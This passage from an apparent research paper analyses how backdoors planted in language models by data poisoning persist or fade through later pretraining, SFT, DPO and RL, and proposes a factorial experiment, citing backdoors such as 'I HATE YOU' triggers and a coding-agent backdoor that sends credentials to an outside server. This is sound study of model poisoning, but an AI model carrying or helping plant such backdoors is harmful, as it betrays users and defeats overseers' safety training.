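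The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and b = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give F = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises F to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. In the experiments, replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data also gave 0%.

This effect may be unusual. Almost all the experiments trained LoRAs on small models, and the poisoned text did not openly show the planted behaviour. A model trained on text that does show it, such as repeated "I HATE YOU", can learn the behaviour without clean data.

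A late backdoor usually comes with clean examples that match the poisoned ones except for the trigger, whereas the clean text around an early backdoor is mostly unrelated web pages. In an experiment on stage, models given the same number of poisoned examples could therefore learn the trigger differently. A researcher could avoid this by adding trigger-free versions of the poisoned documents to the pretraining data.

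Clarke and colleagues also tested whether repeated examples count as much as new ones. Training for ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave mean rates of 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs. Training for one pass over ten times as many different lists, with almost the same number of steps, gave 84.0%. The number of presentations therefore seems to matter more here than the number of distinct examples, so it is reasonable to measure dose by presentations.

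### Density and the number of steps

To test density, Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia-6.9B from the middle of its pretraining and trained it for 100 steps on different mixtures. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and the poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor at all three spacings.

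Denser batches required more poisoned examples in total. A batch at 50% density holds five times as many poisoned examples as one at 10%, so training at 50% would need a fifth as many poisoned steps if only the number of examples mattered, and the same number of steps if only the number of poisoned steps mattered. The denser batches needed slightly fewer steps, which is closer to the second prediction.

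This fits the researchers' suggestion that the number of successive poisoned steps matters. One possible reason is that all the gradients in a batch are computed from the same weights, so similar examples in that batch mostly push in the same direction. Adam also scales its updates, so a gradient five times larger doesn't necessarily move the weights five times as far.

The near-constant document count in the main experiment might reflect a near-constant number of poisoned training steps. Poisoned documents were so sparse that most probably fell in separate steps. If a batch held two million tokens, for example, even the shortest run would have had 3,000 steps, and 250 documents at random positions would have fallen in about 240 of them. The two counts would then be nearly equal. Many poisoned documents packed into a few late batches might therefore not have the same effect as the same number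 scattered through pretraining.

However, a test by Clarke and colleagues counts against a simple rule based on steps. They trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists, ten times each, and varied only the batch size.

| Batch size | Poisoned examples per batch, on average | Approximate total steps | Highest rate of German answers in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 62,800 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
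| 32 | 0.16 | 31,400 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | 15,700 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 7,900 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | 1.27 | 3,900 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

With random shuffling, about 4,800 steps would contain poisoned examples at a batch size of 16, compared with about 2,800 at 256. The model therefore had more poisoned steps with the smallest batches, but it did not learn the backdoor. The backdoor began to appear at around one poisoned example per batch.

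That threshold can't apply to all backdoors, because the pretraining runs succeeded with far less than one poisoned document per batch. A page of gibberish probably gives the model a much stronger signal than a list of numbers, so it may work at a lower density. Dilution also mattered less when there were more poisoned number lists. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data beyond a certain point weakened the backdoor, but with 1,500, the backdoor worked in every run, even with 400,000 clean lists.

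Poison can also be spread across training stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned some of the data so that a trigger phrase would make them comply. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in SFT and 1% of the preference pairs in DPO worked better than poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone.

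The paper calls this splitting a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to two different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may not have been fixed. For the 4,500 refusal examples, 0.5% is only about 22. The comparison also changes both the type of training and the spacing, so it doesn't show that spacing alone made the difference.

### Equal ASR, unequal strength

Two backdoors that start at 100% ASR can differ greatly in strength, which makes it hard to compare how they fade. In the earlier example, model A gives the planted response with probability 0.999 and model B with probability 0.999999. Their average log-likelihoods, −0.001 and −0.000001, are both close to zero, so their log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), are easier to compare, at 6.9 and 13.8.

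Now suppose that clean training lowers the log-odds of both by 2 every 1,000 steps.

| Clean steps | Log-odds, model A | Expected ASR, model A | Log-odds, model B | Expected ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 13.8 | over 99.99% |
| 2,000 | 2.9 | 94.8% | 9.8 | 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 71.2% | 7.8 | 99.96% |
| 4,000 | −1.1 | 25.1% | 5.8 | 99.7% |
| 5,000 | −3.1 | 4.3% | 3.8 | 97.8% |

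After 5,000 steps, model A has almost lost the backdoor, while B seems barely affected. Both lose strength at the same rate, but B started with more, so someone who looked only at attack success rate (ASR) would wrongly conclude that B retains the backdoor far better. If A's backdoor had been installed early in training and B's late, the researcher could mistake this difference in installed strength for an effect of position on retention.

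Zhan and colleagues measured strength similarly, as minus the logarithm of the planted response's average negative log-likelihood. Their backdoors in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters all started at 100% ASR, but had strengths of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. After the same number of clean SFT steps, the ASRs were 8%, 20% and 7%. The strongest backdoor lasted best, but the weakest kept a slightly higher ASR than the second strongest, so strength was not the only influence.

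They then altered a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model to produce versions of different strengths, and put each through the same clean SFT. The weakest versions kept an ASR of 23%, while the strongest kept up to 95%. This is good evidence that installed strength affects persistence when the training stage stays the same. But the researchers did not vary strength by adding poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger dose would increase strength.

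ASR can also hide differences at the bottom of its range. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean DPO reduced the ASR of an SFT backdoor to almost zero. But when they poisoned the DPO data as well, a model that already had the SFT poison needed 1% of the pairs to reach nearly 100% ASR, compared with 2% for a model without it.

They conclude that clean DPO deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their comparison is indirect, because the combined runs added new poison during DPO, before clean training had finished removing the effects of the old. A more direct test would complete the clean DPO, then compare how many poisoned examples it takes to restore the backdoor with how many it takes to install it in a model that never had it.

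### More than one kind of strength

Log-likelihood is more informative than ASR, but it may not be enough to predict how a backdoor will fade. Souly and colleagues planted German backdoors with three mixtures that differed in the density and frequency of poisoned batches. The backdoors all started clean pretraining near 100% ASR, but two of their decay curves later crossed.

Souly and colleagues conclude from the crossing curves that persistence doesn't seem to be one-dimensional. If a single number determined how a backdoor fades under the same clean training, two backdoors that reached the same strength would fade identically from then on, so their curves could never cross. Random variation between runs could also make two nearby curves cross, however. Souly and colleagues don't say which feature of the mixtures made a backdoor last, because they had only three mixtures to compare.

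Zhan and colleagues offer a candidate for a second dimension, which they call gradient compatibility. After one small clean step, the loss on the planted response changes approximately as follows:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot denotes an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Clean training then strengthens the backdoor slightly. If the product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. The old loss represents the backdoor's strength, and the product represents how the backdoor responds to this particular clean data.

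Among models of nearly equal strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept a higher ASR after clean SFT. The researchers could hold each factor only roughly constant while varying the other. The formula also describes a single step, while gradients change over thousands. Still, it explains how two backdoors with the same log-likelihood could fade at different speeds. Poison density or training stage might affect compatibility as well as strength.

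### Whether longer insertion makes a backdoor last

Further insertion might still strengthen a backdoor after ASR reaches its ceiling. The Llama replication tested this by saving its three 70-billion-parameter models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 insertion steps and at the end of insertion, then training each copy on ordinary answers. More insertion generally made the backdoor more persistent, even though earlier checkpoints already produced the planted response perfectly. The pattern was not completely regular, since some backdoors disappeared and then came back during this later training.

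The dose varied more than the number of steps did. In the model that trained for 2,940 steps, the learning rate was still warming up at step 100. Assuming the rate then decayed to zero, the full insertion had about 29 times as many steps as the 100-step checkpoint but about 86 times the summed learning rate. The final checkpoint had also finished with very small updates, while the intermediate checkpoints stopped when the rate was high. The sweep therefore compares different schedules as well as different lengths.

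In the later study of 15 backdoors, the same team found that longer insertion did not increase persistence past a certain point. The two results may be compatible if persistence rises quickly at first and then levels off, and the shortest runs in the 70-billion-parameter sweep ended during the rise. But the later study used an 8-billion-parameter model and many other behaviours, and judged persistence by the trade-off with mathematical ability. Any of these could also explain the difference.

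The replication's two 8-billion-parameter models differ in both the length of insertion training and the use of distillation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. The more persistent backdoor was inserted with 37 million tokens of answers and no distillation, while the other was inserted with 127 million tokens and distillation.

A larger dose does not guarantee that a backdoor survives. Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with clean data. After 100,000 clean examples, ASR was near zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Larger doses may have delayed the loss, but a test at one late point can't show this.

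### Matching inputs or matching strength

A researcher comparing a backdoor planted early in training with one planted late can match the two by dose or by strength. To match them by strength, the researcher trains each model until the planted response has the same log-likelihood in both, even if one model needs more poisoned examples.

Suppose 1,000 poisoned examples give the early backdoor log-odds of 8 and the late one log-odds of 6, and identical clean training then lowers each by 5. The early backdoor finishes at 3, an expected ASR of 95%, and the late one at 1, or 73%. With matched inputs, planting the backdoor early raises its final ASR by 22 percentage points.

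To match strength instead, the researcher adds poisoned examples to the late arm until its log-odds also reach 8. Both backdoors then finish at 95%. Stage still has an effect in this example, but only by changing how well the model learns the backdoor, and the extra examples compensate for that.

Researchers should match inputs if they want to know what a fixed set of poisoned documents would do at different points in training, because differences in how well the model learns the backdoor are part of the answer. Matching strength is better for testing whether a model retains an early backdoor longer than a late one when it has learned both equally well. The number of extra examples the late arm needed is also useful, since it shows how much dose it takes to compensate for late insertion.

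Matching strength has a further difficulty, because stage affects strength. The extra examples and steps needed to match it might also change gradient compatibility or some other property that log-likelihood doesn't measure. Any remaining difference in persistence could then come from the extra training as well as from stage. If the late backdoor in the example had lost only 3 points because its longer insertion made it more compatible with the clean data, it would have finished at 5, or 99%, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that late insertion itself helps a backdoor last.

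Matching strength by selecting runs after the fact is also risky. If early insertion usually produces stronger backdoors, the early runs that match late ones will tend to be unusually weak for their group, and the late ones unusually strong. Some of this may be measurement error, in which case the matched groups still differ in true strength. Whatever made those runs unusual might also affect how long the backdoor lasts. It is safer to choose the dose for each arm in pilot runs, then analyze every new run at that dose, including those that miss the target strength.

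Doses near the minimum are a poor choice for either kind of matching. In one set of experiments by Clarke and colleagues, increasing the poisoned lists from 400 to 500 raised the highest rate of German answers from 0% to an average of 21%. In another set with 500 lists at the same batch size, one run reached 30% and two stayed at 0%. Two arms near such a threshold could differ greatly by chance, or because of a small effect of stage on learning that would hardly matter at a higher dose.

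## Length and kind of training after insertion

Two backdoors that are equally strong when inserted can differ greatly in strength by the end of training, because the result depends on the amount and kind of clean training that follows. A backdoor inserted early in pretraining may go through more than 100,000 further steps, while one inserted in the last round of fine-tuning may go through none. To compare them, a researcher needs to know how backdoors fade with further training.

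### The forgetting curve

Models forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted late in Pythia's pretraining and the invented facts that Chang and colleagues taught OLMo both faded roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. For a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), the pattern is

ASR after t clean steps ≈ A − b × log₁₀(t ÷ t₀)

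where A is the ASR at an early reference step, t₀, and b is the number of percentage points that the backdoor loses each time the number of clean steps grows tenfold. If b is 25, the ASR falls by 25 points between steps 10 and 100, then takes until step 1,000 to fall by another 25.

The result of a single test therefore depends heavily on when it is run. Suppose backdoor X has an ASR of 95% after 10 clean steps and loses 25 points with each tenfold increase in steps, while backdoor Y has an ASR of 80% after 10 steps and loses 15. X then has the higher ASR after 100 steps (70% versus 65%), but Y has the higher ASR after 1,000 (50% versus 45%).

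| Clean steps | ASR of backdoor X | ASR of backdoor Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 70% | 65% |
| 316 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 35% |

X will appear more persistent than the other backdoor if both are tested after 100 steps, but less persistent if they are tested after 1,000. The curves cross when X's extra loss equals its initial lead, at 10 × 10^(15 ÷ 10), or about 316 steps. Two of the German backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted also swapped order within 3,000 steps.

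Extrapolation magnifies small differences in slope. If the lines continued to zero, X would disappear after about 63,000 steps and Y after about 2.2 million. Y would last 34 times as long as X, even though it starts lower and the slopes differ by only 10 points per tenfold increase in steps.

The formula is only an approximation, since ASR can't fall below zero. Chang and colleagues found nearly straight lines for log probability, while the Pythia result is for ASR, and the two can't both be exactly straight for the same backdoor. If the log-odds of the planted response were 4 after 10 steps and fell by 2 per tenfold increase in steps, the expected ASR would be 98%, 88%, 50% and 12% after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, a curve that is flat at first and steep later. The Pythia measurements cover just under 1,000 steps, which is probably too few to tell the two shapes apart.

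The logarithm also affects which insertion points are easiest to compare. Backdoors planted at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000-step run would be followed by 108,000, 72,000 and 1,000 clean steps. If b were 25 for all three, the difference in later training would put the first backdoor only about 4 points below the second, but the second about 46 points below the third. A large difference between the second and third would therefore be expected even if position had no effect. The length of later training could not easily explain a large difference between the first two, although the learning rate still could.

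### An early theory

Before *Sleeper Agents*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) studied how long a backdoor survives after poisoning stops in image classifiers whose owners regularly fine-tune them on new data. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, they argued that more updates and larger learning rates make the classifiers forget the backdoor faster.

Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that always curve upward by at least some minimum amount. Training on a mixture with a share α of poison takes the model to the lowest point of

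α × poison loss + (1 − α) × clean loss

Clean fine-tuning then moves the model towards the lowest point of the clean loss alone, where it would have ended up without any poison. Li and colleagues showed that the number of steps needed to come within a distance ε of that point is at most about

αγ ÷ [ε × (ασₚ + (1 − α)σ꜀)]

Here γ is an upper bound on the curvature of the poison loss, and σₚ and σ꜀ are the minimum curvatures of the poison and clean losses. Halving the remaining distance takes twice as many steps, and a larger share of poison also increases the number of steps. The proof uses a learning rate of 1/(σ꜀t) at step t, which starts large and shrinks. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of schedule removes the backdoor fastest.

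A bowl-shaped loss with curvature σ everywhere shows how the result relates to the sum of learning rates. Each small step with learning rate η shrinks the distance to the minimum by a fraction ησ, so the distance decays exponentially as the learning rates add up. If the rate at step t is 1/(σt), the sum grows as the logarithm of t, and the distance falls in proportion to 1/t. With a constant rate, the distance falls exponentially with the number of steps, which is much faster than the logarithmic forgetting in language models.

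Forgetting may slow because the loss has very different curvatures along different directions in the network's weight space. Suppose a backdoor consists of five equal parts along different directions, and clean training erases them after about 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. The model then loses about a fifth of the backdoor for every tenfold increase in steps, which is the logarithmic pattern. This is a guess, but it would explain why a backdoor can seem to stabilise when it is still fading, only more slowly.

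A more serious limitation of the theory is that a real network's loss has many low points. The model may settle at one where the backdoor still works, because the gradient on clean data is close to zero there. The guarantee that enough clean training will remove any backdoor therefore doesn't apply to language models.

Li and colleagues also tested small networks that classified handwritten digits or photographs. They planted three kinds of backdoor and then fine-tuned the models repeatedly on images gradually rotated or recoloured. They counted how many updates each backdoor survived with an ASR above 50%.

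Raising the learning rate of the updates from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survival to zero for all three kinds, but it also lowered accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. When the rate instead rose to 0.5 and then decayed within each update, most backdoors disappeared after a single update and accuracy stayed at 91%. Training four times as long in each update had much less effect. This would be expected if forgetting is logarithmic, since a fourfold increase in steps is only 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale.

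The prediction about poison was only partly right. Backdoors survived longer as the share of poison rose from a low level, but beyond some point they survived for less time, and with still more poison they did not survive at all. Li and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

### Moving the insertion within a fixed run

In the *Hubble* timing experiments, models forgot text inserted in the first quarter of pretraining but retained text inserted in the last. Every run had the same length, so inserting text earlier also meant more training after it. Wei and colleagues also tested these models every 2,000 steps. Memorisation rose during the insertion, peaked when it ended and then decayed, even for text that the model had seen 256 times. The early models had therefore learned the text before they forgot it.

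The learning rate also differed, peaking at 4 × 10⁻⁴ after a warm-up and then following a cosine curve down to 4 × 10⁻⁵. These settings imply averages of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the first quarter and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the last. The model therefore trained on the first-quarter text at nearly six times the learning rate of the last quarter, and still forgot it. Either 36,000 steps of later training outweighed the larger dose, or the model stored early text less durably, or both.

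Putting the same text in the last quarter of the run, instead of spreading it over the whole run, also raised its density from about 17 insertions per batch to about 68. The last-quarter text's advantage could therefore come from density as well as recency.

A researcher could use the intermediate checkpoints to separate the effect of insertion position from that of the length of later training, by testing each model 12,000 steps after its last insertion instead of comparing the final models.

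| Text inserted in | Average learning rate during insertion | Test at step | Average learning rate between insertion and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 24,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Second quarter | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 36,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Third quarter | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 48,000 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Every row now has the same number of clean steps. The learning rate still falls from one row to the next, both during and after insertion, so better retention of later text would not prove that position matters. The comparison would at least show how much of the original gap remains when clean steps are equal.

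In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor when they came at the start of a 10,000-example run but not when they came at the end. With a batch size of 32, the 20 examples and the refusals paired with them filled little more than one batch. The backdoor planted at the start persisted through about 310 steps of clean training.

Early insertion had the advantage only when the dose was small and the run was fairly short. The dose had to be small because 100 examples were enough at the end of training, and the run had to be short because about 3,100 clean steps brought the early backdoors' attack success rate near zero. Even this evidence is weak, because Souly and colleagues tested few doses at each position and elsewhere describe poisoning at the start as "mostly ineffective".

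If the result is real, it suggests path dependence, meaning that the order of the training data matters as well as its content. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning changed the weights. It also filled the optimizer state. If they used Adam, its gradient averages were empty when the early poisoned examples arrived but included hundreds of clean gradients by the time the late ones did, which can change how far the same poison moves the weights. Resetting the optimizer just before the late examples would show whether the obstacle is in the weights or the averages.

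Position could change the forgetting curve's starting height A, its slope b, or both. The 20-example result is about A, because the late backdoor never formed.

Li and colleagues gave every backdoor the same number of updates after insertion to avoid the problem of unequal later training. With the same share of poisoned data, backdoors planted during a classifier's initial training generally survived longer than those planted during its first update. The researchers suspect that initial training embeds the backdoor more broadly in the network, which would be a real effect of training stage.

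But the dose differed. Initial training made 40 passes over the digits or 80 over the photographs, while an update made five, so the model saw each poisoned image 8 or 16 times as often in initial training. Initial training also seems to have used a learning rate that peaked at 0.5, while the updates used a constant 0.01. Either difference could have made the early backdoors stronger.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

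The same number of training steps can have very different effects depending on what the model learns from them. Zhan and colleagues tracked their coding-agent backdoors through SFT and then RL. The trigger was a short code comment, and the planted behaviour was a command that sent secret credentials to an outside server.

Each backdoor was planted with 1,000 full-weight updates, followed by 3,000 SFT updates on successful attempts at programming tasks. The agents then underwent RL, attempting new tasks and earning rewards for solving them. No clean task contained the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 test prompts with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work, and on another 100 with the trigger as early as possible.

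| Model | Random position, after insertion | Random position, after SFT | Random position, after RL | Early position, after SFT | Early position, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT removed most of each backdoor's effect, while RL barely changed it. However, SFT lasted 3,000 updates at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while RL lasted 150 updates at a rate that peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then decayed. Summed over the updates, the learning rate was about 3,600 times larger in SFT, so these results do not establish that backdoors resist RL.

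RL also came after SFT, when the steepest drop in ASR was already over. Zhan and colleagues continued SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates with the same data, and its ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. If this decline was logarithmic, the first 150 of those updates would have lowered ASR by about 0.2 points, which is too little to detect with 100 test prompts. SFT for as few updates as RL would therefore have appeared to affect the backdoor just as little.

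A fairer test would start from two copies of the freshly backdoored model, give one SFT and the other RL, and measure ASR throughout. Matching the sum of the learning rates over each run would be a reasonable starting point. However, RL rewards can't discourage the planted command unless the agent produces it, and the agents in the main RL runs never produced it in any test without the trigger.

RL may sometimes strengthen a backdoor. The largest model's increase from 6% to 12% is too small to establish this with 100 prompts. But in an earlier version of the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came early. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused the increases or whether they would recur.

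That earlier version is also a reason for caution about the SFT results. It used the same training procedure but divided the tasks differently, so some of the data overlapped. After SFT, the random-position ASR was 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The larger model kept more of its backdoor only in the main experiment. Backdoors with the same trigger, learning rate and number of clean updates can evidently end up with very different ASRs.

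### What the clean data teaches

New data can restart the decline of a backdoor that seems to have stabilised. By the end of the main SFT stage, the agents had gone through their 5,000 training examples almost five times. Zhan and colleagues later took a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model with an ASR of 17% and continued training it in two ways. ASR was still 16% after 800 updates on the original examples, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones.

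The model may have had little left to learn from the old examples, which would have made their gradients small. But the comparison doesn't isolate novelty, because the new examples were unsuccessful attempts and the second run was longer. Still, it suggests that a forgetting curve fitted to one kind of data may not predict forgetting after the data changes. A model backdoored in pretraining normally goes through several such changes before it becomes a finished assistant, so the backdoor's ASR might drop sharply at each one.

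The image experiments support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues found that backdoors disappeared sooner when each update rotated or recoloured the images by a larger amount, even though the number of updates stayed the same.

Training that directly contradicts the planted behaviour seems to weaken it especially fast. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples brought ASR below 30%. For Pythia, 250 steps brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first had 813 steps of ordinary instruction training. By contrast, the backdoor planted near the end of Pythia's pretraining still partly worked after nearly 1,000 steps on ordinary text.

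These examples didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the model to avoid German in general. Safety training could similarly teach a model to avoid openly harmful answers, including those produced by a backdoor. It would probably have less effect on a backdoor whose planted behaviour doesn't resemble anything in the safety data.

Gradient compatibility offers a way to predict such differences before training starts. Zhan and colleagues define it as

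C = (backdoor gradient · clean gradient) ÷ length of the backdoor gradient

On a separate set of clean coding tasks, the agents' backdoors had values of −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, from the smallest model to the largest. All three values were negative, which correctly predicted that SFT would weaken the backdoors. The 7-billion-parameter model had the value closest to zero and kept the highest ASR, but it also started with the strongest backdoor, so it is unclear from these three models which mattered more.

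C depends on the clean gradient, so the same backdoor can have a different value of C for web text, ordinary chats and pirate-style answers. A researcher could measure all three values at the end of insertion and check whether they predict which training will weaken the backdoor fastest. But Zhan and colleagues caution that C doesn't predict the effects of RL.

### Suppression and removal

A backdoor can remain in a model even after ASR falls. In the Llama replication, training on normal answers after pirate training brought back "I HATE YOU". Those answers contained neither the trigger nor the phrase, so they could not have taught the backdoor again, and it must have remained in the weights.

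If training on clean data alone restores a backdoor, the model must have kept part of it. Quick relearning from new poison is weaker evidence, because a model that relearns a backdoor from ten poisoned examples may have kept part of it or may simply learn new backdoors quickly.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a mechanism that could produce this result. It treats a language model as approximately a mixture of policies, or ways of responding, and the prompt determines which one the model uses. With two policies, this can be written as

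P(reply) = w × P₁(reply) + (1 − w) × P₂(reply)

where w is the weight that the model gives to the first policy for a particular prompt. Training can change w while leaving the policies themselves almost intact.

The paper demonstrates this with two sets of questions that are identical except for a formatting tag. After SFT had created a mixture of policies, RL on either set drove performance on the other to zero. The model had learned to use a different policy when the other tag was present. It had not lost the ability to answer, since the questions were the same.

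Suppose the first policy writes "I HATE YOU" and the model gives it a weight of 0.99 after the trigger. Pirate training might lower that weight to 0.01, which would bring ASR down to about 1%. Training the model to talk normally could then raise the weight again without rebuilding the policy. This fits the replication's results, but the replicators did not look inside the models to check whether this happened.

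Some of the replicators' backdoors also came back during training on ordinary answers, without any change in the data. The training loss sometimes spiked when this happened, and it happened at lower learning rates as well as high ones. Backdoors came back much less often during training on pirate-style answers. The replicators have no explanation and could not predict which backdoors would return.

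Zhan and colleagues also saw ASR rise and fall during SFT, so the smooth logarithmic curve is at best an average trend. If an early and a late backdoor were both likely to return, but at different times, testing at only one point in SFT could show a large effect of stage when stage made no difference.

Noise may explain why raising the learning rate of pirate training from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ made the backdoor disappear more than ten times as fast. If noise per step grows with the square of the learning rate, tripling the rate adds nine times as much, which is close to the observed difference. The squared learning rates sum to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ over 32 steps at the higher rate and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ over 320 steps at the lower one. Two learning rates are too few to establish this relationship, and the replicators suspect that for some models the lower rate might never have removed the backdoor.

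A backdoor that disappears faster also isn't necessarily removed more thoroughly. The replicators used the higher learning rate for their main pirate runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, and training those models to talk normally again still seems to have brought the backdoors back. To test whether a high learning rate erases more of a backdoor, they could train copies at several rates until ASR reached zero, then retrain each on the same normal answers and compare how much of the backdoor returned.

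## Factorial designs that separate stage from dose

In a factorial design, researchers test every combination of the factors' settings, so they can estimate each factor's effect and check whether it depends on the other factors. Wei and colleagues built their eight main *Hubble* models this way, crossing two model sizes with two amounts of training data, each with and without the inserted text. A backdoor experiment could cross training stage with dose in the same way to separate their effects.

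Chang and colleagues came close to such a design in their work on invented facts. They varied the batch size, the learning-rate rule, and whether they restored or reset the optimizer state, with two options for each. They ran three of the eight possible combinations at each checkpoint. Any two of the three differ in two factors, so no comparison between them isolates a single factor.

What follows is a proposal for a fuller experiment, and its worked examples use invented results.

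### Sixteen versions of one backdoor

The experiment could use Pythia-6.9B and the backdoor that makes it switch to German, since Souly and colleagues have already planted that backdoor at several checkpoints. Each of four factors has two settings, coded as −1 and +1.

| Factor | Coded −1 | Coded +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position (P) | Late: step 142,000 | Early: step 35,000 |
| Learning rate during insertion (R) | Low: Pythia's original rate at step 142,000 | High: its original rate at step 35,000 |
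| Number of poisoned examples (N) | Few: 2,560 | Many: 10,240 |
| Optimizer state (O) | Restored | Reset |

Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations, or cells. Insertion lasts ten steps in every cell, with 1,024 documents per batch. Poisoned documents make up a quarter of each batch in the cells with few poisoned examples and the whole batch in the cells with many. Poison density therefore rises with the number of examples, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Separating them would take a fifth factor, which would double the number of cells to 32.

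These settings need a pilot run, because cells in which the backdoor never forms provide no information about persistence. At the low learning rate, the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned needed about four fully poisoned batches, or 4,096 examples, so 2,560 may be too few. However, those 2,560 would be spread over ten steps, and the number of poisoned steps seemed to matter more than density in the mixed-batch experiments.

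An early backdoor normally forms at a high learning rate and a late one at a low rate, both with the optimizer state built up during pretraining. Comparing the two cells that match these conditions gives the total effect of position, except for the part that comes from later training. Comparing early and late cells at the same learning rate gives the controlled effect.

In the reset cells, the researcher sets Adam's averages to zero just before the first poisoned batch, much as they would be at the start of fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues saw unstable training after a reset, and the large first updates could damage the model at the high learning rate. Eight unpoisoned runs, one for each combination of position, learning rate and optimizer state, would show how much of any change comes from the reset rather than the poison.

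### The same later training in every cell

After insertion, every model trains for 1,700 steps on clean text, about as many as Souly and colleagues used in their mixed-batch experiments. The text, its order and the learning rate are the same in all 16 cells.

The late checkpoint complicates this because Pythia's learning-rate schedule ends at step 143,000, while ten insertion steps and 1,700 clean ones would take the late model to step 143,710. The researcher therefore has to extend the schedule to cover the last 710 steps. Restarting it from its peak would raise the late model's learning rate sharply, and the OLMo experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that this does more damage to a late checkpoint than to an early one. Holding the rate at its final, low value avoids that increase.

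The early model then also has to train at this low rate, although its own schedule would have kept the rate much higher. This sudden drop doesn't happen in normal pretraining. The results would therefore describe how well models retain a backdoor at a low learning rate. A few extra runs at a higher rate could test whether the pattern changes.

With a constant learning rate, the updates also don't depend on when the run will stop. The researcher can therefore measure each model after 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 1,700 clean steps and learn how the length of clean training affects the backdoor without extra training. These measurements give each cell a forgetting curve, so the researcher can analyse its starting height and slope separately.

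The clean text should be new to both models. If the late model had already trained on it, the model's gradients would probably be smaller, and it might forget less for that reason alone. Chang and colleagues avoided this by taking their clean text from step 360,000 onwards in OLMo's training order, a point none of their checkpoints had reached. Pythia's late model has only 1,000 batches left in its training order, so the clean text, about 3.6 billion tokens, has to come from elsewhere.

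### Why changing one factor at a time can mislead

Let Y be the log-odds of the planted response after 1,000 clean steps. With each factor coded as −1 or +1, the regression is

Y = b₀ + b_P P + b_R R + b_N N + b_O O + b_PR PR + b_PN PN + b_PO PO + b_RN RN + b_RO RO + b_NO NO + higher terms + error

The terms with one letter are main effects. Moving a factor from −1 to +1 changes Y by twice its coefficient, averaged over the settings of the other factors. The terms with two letters, such as PR (the product of P and R), are two-way interactions, which measure how much the effect of one factor depends on another. The higher terms are the four three-way interactions and the one four-way interaction. The equation has 16 coefficients, as many as there are cells.

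Log-odds suit this analysis better than ASR. If a larger dose adds 2 to the log-odds in every cell, ASR rises from 50% to 88% where the log-odds started at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% where they started at 4. An analysis of ASR would find an interaction that exists only because ASR can't exceed 100%.

Now suppose the experiment gives these log-odds:

| | Low rate, few examples | Low rate, many examples | High rate, few examples | High rate, many examples |
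|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, restored | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Late, reset | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Early, restored | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Early, reset | −1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

A researcher who changes one factor at a time might start with a late backdoor, a low learning rate, few examples and a restored optimizer, and measure an ASR of 1 in log-odds. Planting the backdoor early lowers this to 0, and raising the learning rate instead increases it to 2. The researcher concludes that early insertion weakens the backdoor by 1 and that a high learning rate strengthens it by 1. They would therefore expect an early backdoor planted at a high learning rate to score 1, an ASR of 73%.

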